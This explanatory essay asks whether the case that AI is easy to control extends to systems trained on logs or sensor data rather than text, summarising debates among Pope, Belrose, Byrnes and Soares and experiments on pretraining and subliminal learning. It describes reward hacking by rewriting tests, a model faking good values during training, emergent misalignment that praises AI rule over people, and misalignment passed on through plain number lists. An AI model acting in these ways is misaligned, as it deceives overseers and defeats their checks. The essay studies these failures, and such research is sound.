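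## Whether optimism about language models carries over

A written note can give the reason that a drone video or a hospital trace leaves out. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing, much of it about why people act as they do. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose count this among their reasons for optimism and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Some of their premises concern how developers train neural networks and would hold for a network trained only on barometer readings, while others depend on what people have put into the data.

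| Premise | Does it need data made by people? |
|---|---|
| Training can adjust every number inside a network directly | No |
| Developers control everything the network sees in training | No |
| Developers can reset a network's memory and repeat an experiment exactly | No |
| Each generation of controllable systems can help control the next | Partly, because the helper has to know what people want |
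| Human values are simple enough for a network to learn early | Yes |
| Language models already judge complicated actions well | Yes |

Pope and Belrose compare training a network with raising a child. Parents can offer rewards, punishments and a good example, but they cannot change a child's brain directly, and most children still turn out reasonably well. Developers can calculate which small change to each number in a network would improve its score. Pope and Belrose infer that a network secretly planning to kill people would probably lose the plan in training, because the circuits involved could do something more useful for the score. Critics reply that a clever system with the wrong goal might score well so that it can pursue that goal later, in which case training would not correct the goal.

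Training improves a model only at what its score measures. A weather model's score measures errors in pressure and temperature, so complete access to its internals would help developers make it predict those more accurately. To make it considerate, they would need a score for consideration, which would have to come from people.

The argument for the values premise is that people learn values easily. Science is so complex that people must divide it among specialists, but almost everyone in a society understands its values, and children learn them within a few years. Pope and Belrose conclude that values cannot be very complex. A network that steadily becomes more capable should therefore learn them before it becomes dangerous, and should then want to help people keep it moral.

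A short answer can still be hard to find. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes guesses that the innate drives behind human compassion would fit into hundreds of lines of code, but says that nobody knows what those lines are. If children learn values quickly because they are born with those drives, their speed is weak evidence about how quickly a network without the drives would learn.

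The AI researcher Nate Soares made a different criticism in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He thought the essay confused an AI that can work out what people want with an AI that cares about it. Pope replied that Soares had misread an argument about the order of learning. He argued that a network can easily learn human values and easily connect them to its decisions, so an aligned system should arrive before one capable of destroying civilisation. Another participant objected that the essay's examples showed systems judging actions, which is not the same as caring.

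Pope's argument about the order in which networks learn things could apply to text, because moral judgements appear in news reports, novels and complaints about neighbours. But a network cannot learn values at any stage from data that contain no information about them. A weather model, for example, could keep improving indefinitely without values ever becoming the next easy thing to learn.

### When a prediction becomes conduct

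Byrnes had a practical reason for asking Pope and Belrose to limit their essay to systems trained like language models. Some researchers are already trying to build other kinds of systems, and he says they read the essay as confirmation that their work is nearly risk-free.

Byrnes's reason is that a pretrained language model imitates people simply by predicting them. If it predicts a polite reply, it writes one, without needing a wish to be polite or a reward for it. When a person watches somebody else being polite, their brain predicts sounds and images. To act the same way, it must send commands to their own mouth and arms, and there is no simple way to turn the predictions into those commands. On his account, people therefore imitate each other only when they want to.

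Byrnes expects powerful future AI to resemble the brain, with one part that predicts the world and others that choose actions and estimate how rewarding they are. Such a system could predict that people will be kind but itself want something else. He also expects it to keep changing as it thinks, just as a person can learn more about string theory by thinking about it in bed. Controlling what the system sees would then give developers less control over what it becomes. Test results might also go out of date when the system reads something new.

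Byrnes's distinction concerns the learner, so it cuts across the distinction between kinds of data.

| Data | The system outputs its prediction | A separate part chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | A language model after pretraining, or a driving system that imitates drivers | A self-driving car that forecasts other drivers and plans its own route |
| Natural measurements | A weather model | An autopilot that uses weather forecasts to steer a ship |

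The driving imitator is in the same cell as the language model, although it may have been trained without any text. It copies human conduct directly, so this part of the optimistic case extends to behaviour records, but the conduct it copies is whatever the log contains, including the rolling stops. The forecasting car may have just as much information about drivers, but its own behaviour depends on the reward its engineers gave it. Neither system in the bottom row has any human conduct to copy.

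Even language models no longer fit neatly into the first cell. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that most of a chatbot's inclinations came from pretraining, which was followed by a lighter stage of training on human ratings. Developers have since added long periods of trial-and-error training on mathematics, programming and computer tasks. A model trained for long enough to write programs that pass tests will write whatever passes, which may differ from what a human programmer would have written.

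Belrose denied that the argument depended on anything like a language model. She argued that it applies wherever developers use direct access to a network's internals to align it. If a system learns continuously, developers can let it learn during the experiments and observe the results. She also doubted that human brains separate expecting from wanting as cleanly as Byrnes supposes.

Another commenter defended the essay, provided that a system's built-in tendencies do not completely dominate what it learns. He guessed that a system with good values and one that only pretends to have them differ by at most about 1,000 bits of complexity, so very little data should be enough to determine which one training produces.

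A thousand bits would fit in a short text message, but the data have to contain the relevant ones. Observing the driver at the crossing gave a learner 0.16 bits about whether he cared. At that rate, 1,000 bits would take more than 6,000 observations, each about a new question, and driving data bear on only some questions. And if the pretender behaves well throughout training, no observation favours either system.

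Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, which learns Go, chess and shogi by self-play. If its programmers reversed the reward, the same network with the same starting weights would become superhumanly good at losing. So a system with very weak built-in tendencies can still end up behaving in ways its builders would hate. The commenter answered that reversing the reward is an extreme change, and that brains and systems like them are probably more robust to smaller ones.

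If he is right that data outweigh everything built in, the content of the data would matter more. A system that learned almost everything from text would get its values from that text, but it would have no source of values if it learned almost everything from seismometers instead.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on human data

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares think human data help very little even in the most favourable case. In an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider whether training on human data gives an AI a better chance of caring about human concepts, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much."

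They compare the hope to expecting monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet*, and forgiving spelling mistakes, makes success astronomically more likely than asking for all of Shakespeare, but there is still no realistic chance of it. On a smaller scale, a monkey pressing 26 letter keys at random has one chance in about 309 million of typing "Hamlet" at the first attempt. Accepting "Hamle" makes success 26 times as likely, or one chance in about 12 million.

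They argue that a language model learns facts about words such as "love" and "kindness" because these help it predict text. In their view, the model is steered by tangled internal machinery that training produces without anyone designing it. Their example is chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. Human concepts may become part of this machinery, but they expect the result to become something strange in a much more intelligent system. They also think most slightly wrong ways of caring about people would end badly.

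The comparison with monkeys assumes much of what is in dispute. Training corrects a network billions of times towards human writing, whereas nobody corrects the monkeys. Pope and Belrose disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how close this correction brings a network to decent conduct, and how close is close enough. The chatbots' failures are evidence that training on human text does not reliably produce good behaviour. The many ordinary conversations in which chatbots behave well are also evidence, although Yudkowsky and Soares would say that these reveal little about a system far more capable than its users.

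If they are right, avoiding text gives no advantage to systems trained on logs or sensor data, which lack even the small help that text provides.

### What text adds

People choose their words, so text is a record of behaviour. It is especially useful because it can also describe other behaviour, including behaviour that never took place.

| What text can contain | Example | What the driving log lacked |
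|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | "You must not drive on the pavement" | Nobody did, and nobody went round a roundabout forty times either |
| Reasons | "I stopped because I thought the child might run" | The same stop could come from habit, fear of a fine or a queue |
| Blame and apology | "I was looking at my phone. I'm so sorry" | Driving past might have been what the driver wanted |
| Judgements on imaginary acts | "Of course you'd stop for someone carrying a double bass" | No such pedestrian appeared |

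Britain's Highway Code also generally uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice, such as the two-second gap. A log of distances between cars doesn't record that difference, which a reader of the Code can see from one word.

Judgements on imaginary acts are probably the hardest of these to replace. Philosophers have written for decades about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people on to one, though almost none of them has faced that choice. Novelists describe murders in enough detail for readers to blame the murderer. Parents tell children what would happen if everyone behaved as they did. Teaching the same lessons from behaviour alone would require waiting for the acts to happen or staging them.

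Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to text too. A perverse planner could write "I'm so sorry" because he isn't, so a learner needs the normative assumption that people usually mean roughly what they write. But a learner that makes this one assumption can learn many others from text, because people write about how planning goes wrong. They describe forgetting, showing off, giving in to temptation and saying yes when they meant no.

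What people say can be weaker evidence about them individually than what they do. Suppose 95% of caring drivers and 60% of indifferent ones would claim that they always stop for pedestrians. Hearing a driver make this claim raises the odds that he cares by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2.7 for seeing him yield once. But the claim is useful evidence of the norm even when an indifferent driver makes it, since he evidently knows what other people want to hear.

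Writing is also an unrepresentative sample of opinion. People write to the newspaper about the driver who nearly hit them, not about the many who stopped. Some write to encourage cruelty or boast of it. A model trained only to continue text would learn to continue these texts too, which is one reason developers select pretraining data and train models further afterwards.

### Whether language is necessary

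In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues for the stronger claim that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, the economists' name for what can go wrong when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act for it, as when an employer hires an employee.

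LaCroix argues that the problem comes mainly from information that one side has and the other lacks. He holds that conflicting interests are neither sufficient nor necessary to cause it. In the standard economic model, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made the agent do exactly as the principal wished, even if their interests conflicted. And if a principal secretly picks a number and both parties win a prize if the agent guesses it, the agent will usually guess wrong even though they want the same thing. The principal therefore needs a way to communicate complicated wishes, and LaCroix considers language uniquely able to convey them because people can combine words to make a message as specific as they like.

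He rejects inverse reinforcement learning as a substitute because behaviour is too ambiguous and asking people what they want is much quicker than watching them. He considers language necessary but not sufficient.

The contract in the first step depends on somebody being able to enforce it. LaCroix acknowledges that the result comes from an idealised model. A very powerful AI might understand a contract perfectly but have no reason to fear the court, so a conflict of interests alone could cause disaster.

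Small children and animals are a good test of the claim about language. In a 2006 study, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop objects in front of 18-month-olds, most of whom had few words, and then try unsuccessfully to reach the objects. Of 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, usually before he asked for anything. They rarely helped when he had thrown the object down on purpose. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also handed over objects that he was reaching for. The infants and chimpanzees used his movements to work out what he wanted.

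Evidence about still younger infants is weaker. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a puppet show in which one character helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it down. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds then reached for the helper. But in a 2024 study by Lucca and colleagues, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with 567 babies, and 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

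Animals can also learn local customs without language. Van de Waal and colleagues reported in 2013 on wild vervet monkeys that had learned to eat maize of one colour because the other colour tasted bitter. Months later, when both colours tasted fine, males that moved to a group with the opposite habit switched to the local colour. This is a regularity, and perhaps a convention, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the monkeys thought anyone ought to eat the local colour.

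These cases count against the idea that all alignment needs language. They count less against LaCroix, because picking up a dropped peg is much simpler than running a company on somebody's behalf, and he limits his claim to complicated wishes. He accepts that simple signals can align simple ones.

Children also bring expectations to what they see. Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who had once watched an adult do something odd with an object, with no mention of a rule, protested when a puppet did it differently. They had inferred a norm from a single action. That is weak statistical evidence, but children who expect the people around them to have rules, and who want to follow those rules, will often be right. A network trained on pedal positions has no such expectation unless somebody supplies it, so the children's success shows that behaviour can teach norms to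 a learner already suited to learning them.

Another difficulty in applying LaCroix's argument to training data is that it concerns communication between two parties, and learning from stored data involves no such exchange. A robot trained only on demonstrations could have a microphone and ask its owner questions, if it had some way of understanding the answers. Even a model trained on every book ever written could have no way to find out what its current user wants.

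### Experiments with pretraining text

Until recently, claims about how pretraining text affects a model's values were mostly conjecture, because training even one large model is expensive. Researchers have now compared models that differed only in part of their pretraining text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Some models received extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and others received extra documents in which they behaved well. The researchers then described situations to the models and measured how often they favoured the misaligned action. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised it. The differences shrank but did not disappear after the usual later training.

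The documents were about AI systems, and the models apparently applied them to themselves. A model can do this only if it connects "an AI assistant" in a story with its own role. The same story converted into steering angles would not have this effect. The models were small by current standards, and saying what one would do in a described situation is easier than doing it.

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, studied conduct more directly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick, such as rewriting the test that a program is supposed to pass. The researchers wrote one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often does this and another claiming that it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration. Further training on the first set made models more inclined to use such tricks, and training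 on the second made them less so. Later training of the kind developers use in their products removed the worst behaviour but left a slight tendency to pursue a high score.

Text can also teach a model how to handle harmful material. Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote some harmful web pages to include context and explanation, and added examples of refusals that gave reasons. They also labelled harmful passages so the model could steer away from them. Attempts to get harmful answers out of the resulting model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. Because the study combined several measures, the result doesn't establish how much the reasons contributed.

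*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) isolates a reason more clearly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without disclosing the security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, including praise for AI ruling over people. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers used examples with equally insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

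One likely explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned from its earlier training what sort of character secretly gives people dangerous code, and its behaviour shifted towards that character's in general. When the same code was requested for the class, providing it was innocent and did not suggest such a character. If so, the effect of training on a behaviour record depends on what the system was trained on before. A system trained only on code might have learned to reproduce the security holes and nothing else.

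### Owls in the numbers

Other experiments passed on a preference through data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, proceeded as follows:

1. They instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and threw away any answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested form.
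3. They trained a student, which was a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They asked the student in many different ways for its favourite animal.

The student said "owl" 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no special liking for owls had no comparable effect. The researchers also used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

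The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, and the researchers had learned that these two began training from the same initial numbers. They explain the pattern with a theorem, which is easiest to see when the student takes one very small step towards the teacher's outputs:

(student's step) · (teacher's change) ∝ |J × teacher's change|² ≥ 0

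The teacher's change is the difference between its parameters and the starting parameters it shares with the student. J records how much each output moves when each parameter moves. The dot product measures how far two changes point in the same direction, and here it equals a square, so it cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any data, even lists of numbers, therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's other habits or leaves it where it was. If the two networks start from different parameters, J also differs and this guarantee is lost.

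A much smaller demonstration used images of handwritten digits. A student network was trained only on pictures of random noise, to copy only those outputs of its teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It then recognised more than half of a set of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing, but only if it had started with the same initial weights as the teacher.

The number lists are closer to the brake pedal than to the barometer, because they would have been different if the teacher had preferred another animal. Other language models that examined the lists could not reliably detect the preference, but a model closely related to the teacher acquired it just by training on them. A dataset can therefore hold much more information than a particular learner takes from it.

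Logs of human behaviour cannot pass on preferences in this way, because a human driver does not share a starting point with a neural network. Weather measurements cannot either, because the weather has no preferences. The risk arises where a model has produced some of the data. Developers already use models to write instructions for robot episodes, label images and fill gaps in measurements. If the model that labels a sensor feed shares a starting point with the model that learns from it, the labels might also pass on the first model's preferences. Nobody appears to have tested this with sensor data.

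### Systems that read first, and systems that never read

Most new robots, and some driving systems, start from models that have already learned from text. Others have seen only logs or measurements.

| Premise | Text, then driving or robot logs | Text, then sensor data | Logs only | Natural measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can adjust the internals, choose the inputs and repeat tests | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
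| The system takes on human conduct by predicting it | Holds, but the latest conduct comes from the logs | Holds for its words, not for its forecasts | Holds for the actions in the logs | Fails |
| The system learns human values early | Holds to begin with | Holds to begin with | Doubtful | Fails |
| It can judge acts that nobody has performed | Holds if later training preserves it | Holds if later training preserves it | Mostly fails | Fails |
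| It can help control its successors | Possibly | Possibly | Only in tasks like those in its logs | Fails |

If a model is trained on text first, it is unclear how much of what it learned will survive the second stage. Robot training can overwrite links between words and images, and the Diplomacy agents kept their human habits only when later training maintained them. The pretraining experiments suggest that values learned from text also fade gradually. They also suggest that a model that has read a great deal about reckless drivers might treat a million rolling stops as evidence about its own character, as GPT-4o seems to have done with insecure code, and become careless about other things. Or it might have learned that rolling stops are common, and so not generalise from them. An experimenter could test this by training one copy on rolling stops and another on full stops, then comparing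 their answers to questions unrelated to driving.

Sensor data offer fewer clues of that kind, since a series of air pressure readings suggests no character. The more likely harm is that the model loses what it learned from text. If a model is trained for months on pressure readings and its score never depends on what it learned about promises, nothing in the training preserves that knowledge. Mixing some of the original text back in may help, as it did for robots.

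More of the case for optimism applies to a system trained only on logs than Byrnes's objection might suggest. The system imitates people directly, it has no separate goal, and developers can run it in a simulator as often as they like. But it cannot tell which parts of the recorded behaviour people approve of. Developers have to supply that information by choosing which drivers it learns from, penalising collisions or asking people to rate its behaviour. The values then still come from human judgements, but from far fewer than a library contains, and only about situations that somebody thought to include.

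The premises about access and experiments still hold for a system trained only on natural measurements, but developers would have very little conduct to study or correct. They could inspect every number in a weather model and find none. If they attached a reward and let the system act, as with the autopilot, all of its conduct would come from that reward. This would be true even if its picture of the world converged with a language model's, because the same knowledge can serve opposite goals, as when a reversed reward makes a Go champion expert at losing.

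A language model that understands people could review the plans of an autopilot that doesn't, just as it could grade another chatbot's answers, and many tests of behaviour would work on any system whose actions people can observe. The premises that depend on data would then have to hold for the supervisor instead of the system being trained. This works only as far as the supervisor can tell what the plans would do. If a plan says in words that the boat will pass a crowded ferry at 30 metres, it is easy to object to. If the autopilot's output is a list of rudder angles, one every tenth of a second, something has to work out where the ferry will be before anyone can object.
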